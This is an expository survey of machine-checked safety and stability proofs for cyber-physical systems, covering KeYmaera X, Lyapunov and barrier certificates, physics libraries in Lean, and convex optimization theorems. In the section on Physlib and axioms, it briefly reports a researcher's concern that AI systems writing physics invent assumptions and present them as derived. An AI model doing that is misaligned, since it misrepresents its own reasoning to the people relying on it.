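The question mark marks a test, ∪ is a choice and the star means any number of rounds. In each round the car may keep its speed only if it has room to travel for T seconds and then brake; otherwise it must brake. The car then moves for at most T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 ends the motion when the car stops, since the equation would otherwise send it backwards. At 20 meters per second with T = 0.5, the test requires 50 meters of room.

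The safety claim is

x + v²/(2b) ≤ m → [program] x ≤ m,

where b is positive, T and the starting speed aren't negative, and the square brackets mean "after every run of the program". The proof shows that E ≤ m survives each round. Braking leaves E unchanged. Keeping the speed raises E by at most v·T, and the test has already made room for that. By induction, E ≤ m holds after any number of rounds.

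The program doesn't specify when the car brakes, so the proof covers every controller that satisfies the test. A neural network could choose when to brake, provided that a few lines of ordinary software override it when the test fails.

*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) explains that a hybrid program can have no runs, which makes any bracketed claim about every run automatically true. An engineer could make a serious mistake by adding x ≤ m to the condition on the motion. The model would then exclude every collision, and the safety claim would be provable even for a car without brakes.

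According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the core of KeYmaera X, the part on which soundness depends, has fewer than 2,000 lines. But the prover sends inequalities between real numbers to Mathematica or Z3, which are large outside programs. Methods that produce a checkable proof of such inequalities exist, but they work only for problems with few variables. The size of the core therefore slightly understates how much software a user has to trust.

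### Aircraft on a collision course

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports that users of the older prover KeYmaera had already verified elevators, surgical robots and lane controllers for highway traffic. A later case is ACAS X, the Federal Aviation Administration's system for preventing midair collisions, which tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

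*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the main safety theorem. In each round, the system either issues new advice, which must lie in a region of safe advice, or keeps the old advice. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. If the encounter starts in the safe region, no collision occurs, however many rounds follow. The models depend on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

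The proof defined the safe region implicitly, by requiring the aircraft's computed positions to be far enough apart at all relevant times. The region also has an explicit formula, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows that the safety theorem carries over to it easily. Neither version proves that the software in an aircraft gives only advice from the region, so someone has to check that separately.

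*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) points out that the other aircraft also has a pilot, and that two pilots with different views of the danger can interfere with each other. Because a hybrid program has only one player, the paper turns the verified models into games and uses a version of the logic made for two players.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

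Engineers also want a system to settle after a disturbance. Suppose a steering controller pulls a car back to the middle of its lane. If x is the distance from the middle and v is the sideways speed, a simple model is x′ = v and v′ = −x − v.

The middle of the lane is an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every path starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. Stability can be proved with Lyapunov's theorem, which requires a continuous function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V never increases along any path, the equilibrium is stable. If V's rate of change along paths is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, paths that start nearby also converge to it.

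For the steering model, V = x² + v² has the rate of change

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v².

This is never positive, so the equilibrium is stable. But it is zero whenever v is 0, even when the car is far from the middle, so the theorem doesn't show that the car returns. LaSalle's invariance principle shows that it does, because a path confined to a closed and bounded region approaches a set of states in which V has stopped changing, and a path starting in this set never leaves it. In the steering model, v stays at 0 on any path in this set, so v′ = −x is also 0 and the car is in the middle.

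A barrier certificate is a similar tool for safety. It is a function B that is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. If B never decreases along a path, the system can't reach an unsafe state. It is also enough that B increases wherever it equals 0. For the braking car, m − x − v²/(2b) is a barrier certificate. (The supermartingale that bounded the risk of a robot falling off a ledge is the version for random systems.)

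As with the supermartingale, the hard part is finding the function.

### Guessing a function and checking it

*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a certain class of polynomial differential equations, whether its equilibrium is stable and attracts every path. The paper's Lean code includes a reduction from the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) to Lyapunov stability.

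In practice, an outside program proposes a function and a more reliable one checks it. If the function is a polynomial, the proposer can look for a way to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)²,

so the left side can't be negative. Finding the squares is a numerical optimization problem, but a proof assistant can check them by multiplying out the brackets. Devadze, Magron and Streif used certificates of this kind in the proof assistant Minlog, for polynomial systems that move in steps. The difficulty is that numerical solvers round their results, and an identity that is off in the ninth decimal place is false.

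The function can also be a neural network. A program trains the network on sample states, a verifier searches for a state where an inequality fails, and training continues with that state added to the samples. The most common networks, called ReLU networks, consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains that such a function has no derivative at a kink, so the usual test of its rate of change doesn't apply there. An earlier method had to go through all the ways the pieces meet along the boundary of the safe set, which takes a lot of computation.

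Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a language model propose the functions instead. They collected 105 problems about stability and safety and divided each proposal into separate inequalities. Most of these went to SMT solvers, which search for a counterexample or show that none exists. The rest went to Lean, where an AI agent wrote the proofs. In one example the barrier was 1 − x₁² − x₂², and the solvers quickly verified three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. The agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt by showing that the barrier's rate of change is at least 0.3 wherever the barrier is 0.

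The system solved 81 of the 105 problems. Cao and colleagues also tested older methods, which often relax the conditions, for example by ignoring a small region around the equilibrium. On the 51 problems that at least one of these methods could handle, the older methods solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those solutions passed the exact conditions. The new system solved 40 of the 51. But Lean checked only 43 of the 296 inequalities behind the new system's 81 solutions, and for the rest a user has to trust an SMT solver.

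Outside programs can also propose regions that enclose all paths. October's Lean project on differential equations could follow only a single starting state, but a month later *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) presented a Lean checker for regions of starting states. A solver divides the time into short steps and supplies a polynomial with an error interval for each. The checker applies the integral from the Picard–Lindelöf theorem to every path within the interval. If the results lie strictly inside the interval, the true paths do too.

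Qian and Platzer checked 17 certificates from three widely used solvers in Lean. Lean accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach. A rejected certificate can still describe a correct region, but the rejections led Qian and Platzer to bugs, and they then found examples of wrong regions from both solvers. Without the checker, an engineer could have used such a region in a safety argument. The Lean proofs depend on compiled code, which adds one axiom to the usual three.

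### Stability in Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq had the general theorems about stability before Lean did. In *A formal proof in Coq of LaSalle's invariance principle* (2017), Cohen and Rouhling proved a slightly improved version of the principle. They were working toward a proof about the inverted pendulum, a standard test for control methods in which a rod balanced on its pivot falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Rouhling completed that proof in 2018, in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function for the Inverted Pendulum*.

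Both proofs assumed that solutions exist, because Rocq had no suitable theory of differential equations. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* supplied the missing theory in September 2026 and reused the 2017 proof for a humanoid robot. The robot uses its sensors to estimate which way is up, and an error could make it fall on someone. The Rocq proof shows that the estimate always converges either to the correct value or to one that is exactly upside down. Engineers have also proved on paper that the estimate converges to the correct value from almost every starting state, but this part isn't formalized yet and needs further theory, including linearization near an equilibrium.

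Isabelle's users have concentrated more on verifying hybrid programs. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that can certify the solution of a differential equation or use an invariant instead. *Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) describes obtaining solutions from the Wolfram Engine or SageMath and checking them in Isabelle. Isabelle has less to offer for stability. The Rocq team knew of no general Lyapunov theory in Isabelle or Mathlib.

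### Control theory in Lean

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, July 2026) presents a Lean library outside Mathlib with several versions of Lyapunov's theorem and LaSalle's principle. Its definition of stability needs only a function that gives the state at each time from each starting state, not a differential equation, so one theorem covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems. It also covers stable sets, such as a circular track that a vehicle should stay close to.

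The library also contains the small-gain theorem. Suppose two components feed into each other, one amplifying signals by at most γ₁ and the other by at most γ₂. If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, disturbances can't grow without limit as they go round the loop. With gains of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a disturbance entering at one point causes a signal there at most 1/(1 − 0.5 × 1.5) = 4 times as large. An engineer could use the theorem to join two parts of a machine without analyzing the whole machine again. Isabelle has had a version since 2017.

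Doll and Shames couldn't give a complete general proof of stability for equilibria of differential equations because Mathlib still lacked global existence theorems. They did prove stability for x′ = −rx, whose solution is known. Mathlib also lacks an existence theorem for equations with inputs that can jump, such as brake commands.

Other control projects in Lean are newer or smaller. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) mention two collections of control proofs from 2026 in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*. They also formalized a lemma about recovering random noise from measurements, taken from a standard textbook by Lennart Ljung. They found that the lemma holds with probability 1, although its wording suggests that it holds in every case. This difference is harmless for most engineers, but it matters for a formal safety claim about "every run".

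### The price of a separate prover

KeYmaera X lets an engineer write the controller and the motion in one short formula, and it has rules designed for this kind of proof. Mathlib has nothing comparable, so a user working in Mathlib alone would first have to define what a run of the braking program is.

A proof in KeYmaera X can't use Mathlib's theorems about random sensor errors. KeYmaera X is also slow at numerical calculation. When Qian and Platzer gave it one of Ariadne's certificates, it took 459 seconds to check the first 10 of 10,001 steps. Their Lean checker finished all of them in 103 seconds.

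They built that checker on dLean, an encoding of differential dynamic logic in Lean. Isabelle, Rocq and the prover PVS also have encodings. An encoding puts the logic in the same system as a large library, but someone still has to connect the encoded formulas to the library's theorems before one proof can use both.

Neural controllers make the separation a bigger problem. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one earlier group that proved a property of a network with one tool, proved in KeYmaera X that the property makes the whole system safe, and combined the two results. That group combined them on paper, so no program checked that both proofs were about the same property. Daggitt and colleagues instead write the property once, in a language called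 Vehicle, whose compiler translates it for a network verifier and for Rocq, Isabelle, Agda or Imandra.

One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. If the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. They proved this in all four systems. The car moves in discrete steps and its sensor errors have a fixed limit, so the proof needs no probability theory. They also used Rocq to verify a medical device whose state changes continuously, which they believe is the first such proof for a neural controller in a general-purpose proof assistant.

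## Physics in proof assistants

The proof that a braking car stops in time started from the equation v′ = −b. An engineer gets that equation from Newton's second law, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. If the brakes slow a car of mass m with a constant force F, then b = F/m. A proof assistant can check everything that follows from these assumptions, but not whether a real car's brakes produce a constant force.

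Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions suit the system. Lean can check only the first. Physicists also use units, approximations, and laws that hold only under certain conditions, and a formal version has to make all of this explicit.

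### Laws as assumptions

A Lean user can add Newton's law as a global axiom or as a hypothesis of a particular theorem. As hypotheses, the two assumptions about the car look like this:

```
theorem constant_braking
    (hm : 0 < m)
    (newton : ∀ t, force t = m * deriv v t)
    (brakes : ∀ t, force t = -F) :
    ∀ t, deriv v t = -(F / m)
```

Lean would accept a proof of this, but no real car satisfies the hypothesis about the brakes. The hypothesis covers all times t, but the braking force disappears once the car has stopped, so it should cover only the time before the car stops. People reading a proof on paper fill in such limits without noticing.

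Krippendorf and colleagues advise against stating physical laws as axioms, because two incompatible axioms can make every later result worthless. Stating the laws as hypotheses instead makes each theorem's assumptions explicit and lets anyone apply the theorem to another system that obeys the same laws. Someone still has to show that such a system exists, because a theorem is true but useless if nothing can satisfy its hypotheses. The same is true of a claim about all runs of a hybrid program that has none.

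*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) applies this method to the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes how a certain quantum theory behaves at low energies. Physicists trust the solution, but nobody can prove it until the theory itself has been rigorously constructed. Douglas wrote the physical assumptions as eight named hypotheses and used Lean's axioms only for known mathematics that he hadn't formalized. Lean's command for listing axioms therefore shows the unformalized mathematics, while the physical assumptions appear in the theorem's statement.

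Douglas is particularly concerned about physics written by AI systems. He thinks their typical mistake is to invent an assumption and present it as if they had derived it. Lean can't check whether an assumption is good physics, but a Lean proof must state the assumption explicitly.

### Small angles

A pendulum of length L obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Textbooks replace sin θ with θ "for small angles", which makes the equation easy to solve.

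If a Lean user adds the hypothesis that sin θ = θ for every θ, they can prove anything, including a false claim that a car is safe. Since sin π = 0, the hypothesis implies that π = 0, which is a contradiction. Limiting the hypothesis to angles below 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) doesn't help, because the equation is false for every angle except 0.

An inequality solves the problem:

|sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6.

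The error in the simplified equation is at most 0.00017 at 0.1 radians and at most 0.021 at 0.5 radians, but an engineer needs the error in the motion. If a pendulum 9.8 meters long (so that g/L is 1) is released from rest at 0.1 radians, it never swings further than that, by conservation of energy. The simplified equation doesn't magnify gaps between paths, so its solution drifts from the true motion by at most 0.00017 radians per second. This replaces the vague phrase "for small angles" with a theorem that 0.1 cos t gives the angle to within 0.01 radians for the first minute.

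The time limit matters because a real pendulum swings slightly more slowly than the simplified one. After about 800 full swings, or 84 minutes, the two are on opposite sides.

Krippendorf and colleagues observe that physicists don't routinely state error bounds and conditions like these, and want them to. Where nobody can prove a bound, the user can assume one, for example that a formula for tire friction is within 5% of the true value on dry roads at speeds below 30 meters per second. The safety proof then depends on an assumption that engineers can test.

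### Meters and seconds

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds instead of newton-seconds. Such mistakes are still common. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

A type system can catch many of them. In this Lean example, the type of each quantity includes its powers of length and time:

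```
structure Quantity (length time : ℤ) where
  value : ℚ

def Quantity.add {l t : ℤ} (x y : Quantity l t) : Quantity l t :=
  ⟨x.value + y.value⟩

def distance : Quantity 1 0 := ⟨40⟩    -- 40 meters
def delay    : Quantity 0 1 := ⟨1/2⟩   -- half a second

#check Quantity.add distance distance  -- accepted
#check Quantity.add distance delay     -- rejected
```

A length has type Quantity 1 0, a time has type Quantity 0 1, and a speed would have type Quantity 1 (−1). Addition requires both quantities to have the same type, so Lean rejects the last line. A rule for multiplication would add the powers, so a speed times a time would be a length.

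This example tracks dimensions, such as length, but not units, such as meters. Lean would accept a distance entered in feet instead of meters. It would also accept the Orbiter's mistake, because the two confused units both measure force multiplied by time.

*Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023) describes an Isabelle library in which each quantity's type includes both its dimension and its system of units, so a user can't mix metric and imperial quantities without converting them. The library covers the seven base quantities of the International System of Units, and Foster and Wolff designed it for models of robots and other machines. Isabelle's types can't contain numbers, so "length per time, multiplied by time" and "length" are different types. An extra procedure reduces such types to a common form.

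Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, store a quantity's dimension as ordinary data next to its number, instead of in its type. Lean accepts the sum of a distance and a time but leaves its dimension unspecified, so a user can't prove anything useful about it. Their formula for the energy between two molecules even accepts a temperature in place of a distance, and the mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove that the result is an energy. But this design makes it easy for users to add new dimensions, such as currency.

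Allen's design is the strictest. He defined a small programming language and proved its properties in Lean. In this language, adding meters to feet is an error until the programmer writes a conversion. A checker also tests whether the declared conversion factors are consistent. If a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 meters, a yard has to be 0.9144 meters, so the checker rejects a mistyped 0.9.

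None of these systems can detect a wrong pure number. The car's stopping distance is v²/(2b), but v²/(4b), which is half that distance, is also a length. The Buckingham Pi theorem, which Allen and Bobbin et al. each formalized, implies that if the stopping distance depends only on v and b, it must be some number times v²/b, but dimensions can't determine the number.

Lean's users also have too many unit systems. There are at least five, including those of Bobbin and colleagues and Allen, and a length in one isn't automatically a length in the others. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote one for fun and posted it in *physical units*, a discussion that Walck (2025) opened. The library *lean-units* adapts some of Tao's code, though its support for formal proofs is unfinished. *Lean4Physics* (2025), a framework for testing language models on college physics, has its own system.

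### Physlib

The main physics library for Lean is Physlib. It began in 2024 as HepLean, a project by the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith. The founding paper, *HepLean* (2024), set out to put definitions, theorems and calculations from high-energy physics into Lean. The project later widened its scope and became PhysLean. In 2026 it merged with a library for quantum information and took its present name. (*Lean4Physics* uses a different library that is also called PhysLib.)

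Physlib now has three parts. The core library contains carefully reviewed work, including basic electromagnetism, quantum field theory and string theory. PhyslibAlpha accepts large or AI-written contributions after a quick review, but the maintainers don't promise to repair them when they break. The third part, QuantumInfo, still shares almost no code with the core.

According to Tooby-Smith, contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do in their papers, and prove what follows from it. Someone can later derive that starting point from a deeper theory, but the maintainers don't try to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. What physicists assume without proof therefore enters as a definition or a hypothesis, and even the quick review for PhyslibAlpha checks that a contribution adds no axioms.

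Physlib has seven maintainers and, unlike Mathlib, no paid reviewers. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists only two packages that depend on it.

Particle physics and quantum information are its strongest subjects. *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) adds the shorthand physicists use for tensors, the arrays of numbers that appear throughout relativity. *Physics as Code* (2026) uses Lean to organize the search for theories that unify the forces between particles, and proves that a classification of the possible charges is complete.

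The quantum information library contains a proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which is about how reliably measurements can distinguish many copies of one quantum state from a family of alternatives. Researchers had already found a gap in the original proof. Krippendorf and colleagues report that the formalization checked a corrected version and exposed further minor imprecisions.

### An error in a Higgs paper

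The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex fields that gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. The potential energy of the two doublets must have a lower limit, or they could release energy without end. Physicists call the potential stable if it has such a limit.

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) shows that a test for the potential's stability is wrong. Maniatis and three colleagues published the test in 2006, in a paper that physicists still cite widely. Tooby-Smith chose the test for Physlib because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize.

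The potential has the form

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where K ≥ 0 is the combined strength of the doublets and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. For a single k, V has a lower limit if J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is 0 and J₂ isn't negative. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable if this condition holds for every k.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the test, because J₄ is 0 only if k₁ = 1, and a vector of length at most 1 then has k₂ = 0. But for negative k₂, the lowest value of V is

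−k₂² / (4(1 − k₁)²).

For k = (0.8, −0.6, 0) this is −2.25. For unit vectors with k₃ = 0, it falls to about −25 at k₁ = 0.98 and −250 at k₁ = 0.998, and it keeps falling as k₁ approaches 1. Each k has a lower bound, but no single bound works for every k. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens's early mistake with the constant C also came from confusing "for every" with "there is".

Tooby-Smith also proved a correct test for stability. V is stable exactly when there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0 and, if J₂ < 0, then J₂² ≤ 4c·J₄.

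He doesn't expect the error to affect many later results. It concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the J₄ part, for which the 2006 conclusions stand. To his knowledge, this was the first non-trivial error anyone had found by formalizing a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first in physics that anyone had tried to formalize, so he worries that there are many more errors. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake is easy to repeat, for example by an engineer who checks a machine's energy function along one direction at a time.

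### Physics for machines

Less formal work has been done on the more ordinary physics needed to model a real machine. In January 2026, PhysLean's *TODO list* had 50 open items in classical mechanics, including the definition of a damped oscillator (a mass on a spring, slowed by friction) and its equation of motion. The model of a car returning to the middle of its lane, x′ = v and v′ = −x − v, is a damped oscillator. Some of the items on the list may be finished by now, and *Formalized Proofs in Physics*, a contributor's page, mentions newer additions to Physlib on mechanics and fluid dynamics. The deep theorems about fluids, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, are in separate projects.

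Chemical engineers have done some of the most practical work. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) covers basic thermodynamics, the equations of motion and the BET equation, which describes how gas molecules form layers on a surface. *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) presents a Lean program that calculates the energy between molecules, and compares its results with official US benchmarks. As Bobbin and colleagues point out, the proofs are about real numbers, but the program runs on rounded ones. Some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper have also formalized constant-temperature chemical reactors, and *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) extends this kind of work to circuits.

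Krippendorf and colleagues give only one example from biology, a formal language for describing biochemical reactions. Such a language is far from a model of how a patient's blood sugar responds, which would be needed to prove that an insulin pump is safe.

These gaps are probably less serious for safety proofs than the gaps in mathematics. An engineer can write down the equation of a damped oscillator in a few lines and apply Doll and Shames's stability theorems to it without waiting for Physlib, but a missing theorem about random processes could take months of work by hand.

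Friction, wear and drag are harder to formalize because engineers usually describe them with formulas fitted to measurements. Krippendorf and colleagues acknowledge that such fields may look unsuitable for formalization, and recommend explicit error bounds for them too. For the car, the most important physical assumption may be a single lower bound on the braking force that the tires can deliver on a wet road.

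A shared library would save work when engineers combine models if its definitions match those used elsewhere. Physlib builds on Mathlib, but their definitions don't always match. One proof in *LeanFlow* (2026) needed results about distributions from both libraries, so it had to include a bridge between Physlib's real-valued distributions and Mathlib's complex-valued ones.

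## Convex analysis and optimization

An engineer trains the car's neural network by searching for numbers that minimize its loss, a measure of its errors on a set of examples. The programs that look for Lyapunov functions and sums of squares also search for suitable numbers. Both searches are optimization problems, in which the aim is to find the point where a function is smallest. Such problems are far easier to solve when the function is convex.

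### Convex functions and their slopes

A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, for all points x and y and all weights a and b that are at least 0 and add up to 1,

f(ax + by) ≤ a·f(x) + b·f(y).

Any local minimum of a convex function, such as x² or |x|, is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is only the lowest nearby. Mathlib has this theorem and much else about convexity. In September 2026, Loogle, a search engine for Lean libraries, found 229 definitions and theorems that mention convex functions.

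The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of f's partial derivatives at x, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Many optimization methods subtract a multiple of the gradient from a point, but Mathlib's general derivative is a linear map, and Lean doesn't allow subtracting a linear map from a point. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Li, Wang et al., 2024) therefore defines the gradient as a vector. That definition is now in Mathlib, but most of the paper's library, Optlib, is still separate from Mathlib.

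|x| has no gradient at 0, because of the kink. Optlib covers such functions with subgradients. A vector v is a subgradient of f at x if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨v, y − x⟩

for every y, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. At 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x|.

Optimization researchers call f L-smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, so that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. (This is a weaker condition than the smoothness in the Navier–Stokes problem.)

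### Why gradient descent works

Gradient descent starts at a point x₀ and repeatedly moves downhill:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − ∇f(xᵢ)/L.

If f is convex and L-smooth and has its lowest value f\* at x\*, then after k steps

f(x_k) − f\* ≤ L‖x₀ − x\*‖²/(2k).

In the proof, g stands for ∇f(xᵢ).

1. Smoothness limits how far f can rise above its tangent: f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖². Putting in x = xᵢ and y = xᵢ₊₁ gives f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ f(xᵢ) − ‖g‖²/(2L), so f never increases.
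2. A convex function lies above its tangents, so f(xᵢ) − f\* ≤ ⟨g, xᵢ − x\*⟩.
3. Together these give f(xᵢ₊₁) − f\* ≤ ⟨g, xᵢ − x\*⟩ − ‖g‖²/(2L). The right side equals (L/2)(‖xᵢ − x\*‖² − ‖xᵢ₊₁ − x\*‖²), as multiplying out the last square shows.
4. Add these inequalities for the first k steps. All the distances cancel except the first and the last, so the k errors add up to at most (L/2)‖x₀ − x\*‖².
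5. Since f never increases, the last error is the smallest. It is therefore at most the sum divided by k.

With L = 10, a starting distance of 1 and 500 steps, the error is at most 10/(2 · 500) = 0.01. The bound can be loose. For example, the function 5x² also has L = 10, but gradient descent reaches its minimum in one step.

| Step | What a library must contain | Where Lean has it |
|---|---|---|
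| 1 | Gradients, Lipschitz functions, the mean value theorem | Ingredients in Mathlib, the bound in Optlib |
| 2 | The link between convexity and gradients in several dimensions | One-dimensional version in Mathlib, general version in Optlib |
| 3 | Inner products | Mathlib |
| 4 | Finite sums | Mathlib |
| 5 | Induction | Mathlib |

The gap in step 2 is small. Mathlib's *Convexity of functions and derivatives* covers functions of one real variable, and the general case follows by restricting f to the line between two points. Lyu (2026) published much the same steps in Isabelle in August, as separate layers so that others can reuse them for methods with constraints.

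Optlib contains the whole theorem, for any fixed step size up to 1/L. Li and colleagues noticed that their proof doesn't require x\* to be a minimum, so the bound holds for any comparison point. This is useful for log(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common loss function that keeps decreasing and has no minimum. Their Lean statement is about step k + 1, which avoids dividing by zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so at k = 0 the formula above would imply that the starting point is already optimal.

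Optlib also has a much faster convergence rate for strongly convex functions, which remain convex when (m/2)‖x‖² is subtracted for some positive m. With m = 1, L = 10 and a step size of 2/11, the squared distance to the minimum is multiplied by at most 81/121 at each step, and 16 steps guarantee the error of 0.01 that took 500 steps before. According to Reservoir's *optlib*, the library had several other methods by June 2026, including Nesterov's accelerated method, whose error falls in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k. AI systems can now extend this kind of work. *AutoOPT*, the system in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), produced a Lean project with ten theorems about an accelerated method in 7,384 lines.

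### Random gradients

The exact gradient of a network's loss f depends on every training example, so computing it for each step takes too long. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a few random examples. The usual assumptions are that f is L-smooth and that, at any given point, the estimate's expected value equals the exact gradient and its variance is at most a constant σ².

In June, Optlib's developers still listed stochastic methods as future work. By September, *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) had presented an AI system that wrote 33 Lean developments of optimization algorithms, totaling about 491,000 lines. They include 22 from a textbook by Guanghui Lan and several methods for training neural networks. Mathlib had the general probability theory and convex analysis, but very little to connect them to these algorithms.

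Much of that connection concerns noise. The algorithm's current point depends on earlier samples, so it is random. The proofs therefore need the estimate to be right on average given everything that has happened so far, which makes the accumulated noise a martingale. Published proofs often don't distinguish this condition from being right on average at a predetermined point.

Read literally, Lan's assumptions for one accelerated method allow the same random sample to be used at every step, and the theorem's bound can then fail. Suppose f(x) = x²/2 and the estimated gradient is x + Z, where Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average at any fixed x, but if Z is the same at every step, the algorithm moves toward −Z instead of the minimum at 0. In a five-step example, the mean squared gradient is 0.211, above the theorem's bound of 0.167. Drawing a new sample at each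 step solves the problem.

Wang and colleagues found 28 such discrepancies in the published sources. Most are wrong formulas or gaps in a single step, and the final theorem may well still hold, but one textbook corollary is false. The published algorithm for MARS, a training method, limits the size of its gradient estimates. The proof omits this limit, so it applies to a different algorithm from the one people run.

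The Lean versions could also differ from the published theorems. An AI judge reviewed changes to the statements, and reviewers gave 15 of the formalizations an average score of 6.3 to 6.4 out of 7. A score of 6 still allows a few minor hidden assumptions.

Other formal proofs make different assumptions. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 Lean proof by Ben Cassie for stochastic gradient descent with bounded noise. The Q-learning proof in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* allows samples to depend on one another, as an agent's experiences do. It uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which establishes that certain random quantities converge even if they tend to rise a little, as long as the expected rises have a finite sum.

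### What the theorems imply about training

Neural network losses are not convex. For example, a network with two weights could receive the required brake force r and output w₁w₂r. The correct output is r, so the squared loss at r = 1 is (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is 0 when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. If it were convex, it would also be 0 at the midpoint, where both weights are 0, but it is 1 there.

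Part of the proof for gradient descent still works, because step 1 doesn't use convexity. Adding up its inequalities shows that the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the first k steps is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f\*)/k, where f\* is now any lower limit on f. With L = 10, a starting loss at most 1 above that limit and 500 steps, the average is at most 0.04. For stochastic gradient descent with a step size α of at most 1/L, the corresponding bound on the expected average is

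2(f(x₀) − f\*)/(αk) + αLσ².

More steps reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the engineer has to take smaller steps or average more examples. With the same L and starting loss, and with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the bound falls to 0.02 after 200,000 steps.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. In the tiny network, the gradient is zero when both weights are 0, so training that starts there never changes them, and the controller never brakes. Random starting weights would avoid that point, but the theorem can't rule out other bad points where the loss is nearly flat. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) covers Zoutendijk's theorem, a standard tool for methods that choose each step's length by searching along a line. Zoutendijk's theorem also leads to small gradients when the loss isn't convex.

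TorchLean's *Optimization Theory*, part of the documentation of a Lean library for neural networks, states convexity and smoothness as explicit hypotheses and does not claim that every training run converges. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* schedules online convex optimization for the project's first year and deep learning for its third.

These convergence theorems imply nothing about when the car's trained network brakes. Even a proof that training reaches the lowest possible loss would cover only errors on the training examples, not generalization, which is how well the network does on new ones.

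### Duality and the KKT conditions

A safety proof can bound the behavior of a trained network without covering how it was trained. Convex optimization is useful for finding such bounds.

Suppose the problem is to minimize x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is obviously 1, but a proof has to rule out every smaller value. Pick a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and look at x² + λ(1 − x). Wherever the constraint holds, this is at most x², so its lowest value over all x, which is λ − λ²/4, is a lower bound for the original problem. This fact is called weak duality. Finding the multiplier with the best bound is the dual problem. Here the best choice is λ = 2, which gives a bound of exactly 1, and the proof fits on one line:

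x² − 1 = 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)² ≥ 0.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe such a matching pair of a point and its multipliers. For the problem of minimizing f(x) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for each j, they are:

- x satisfies every constraint.
- Every multiplier λⱼ is at least 0.
- ∇f(x) + Σλⱼ∇gⱼ(x) = 0.
- λⱼgⱼ(x) = 0 for each j, so only constraints that x just barely meets can have a positive multiplier.

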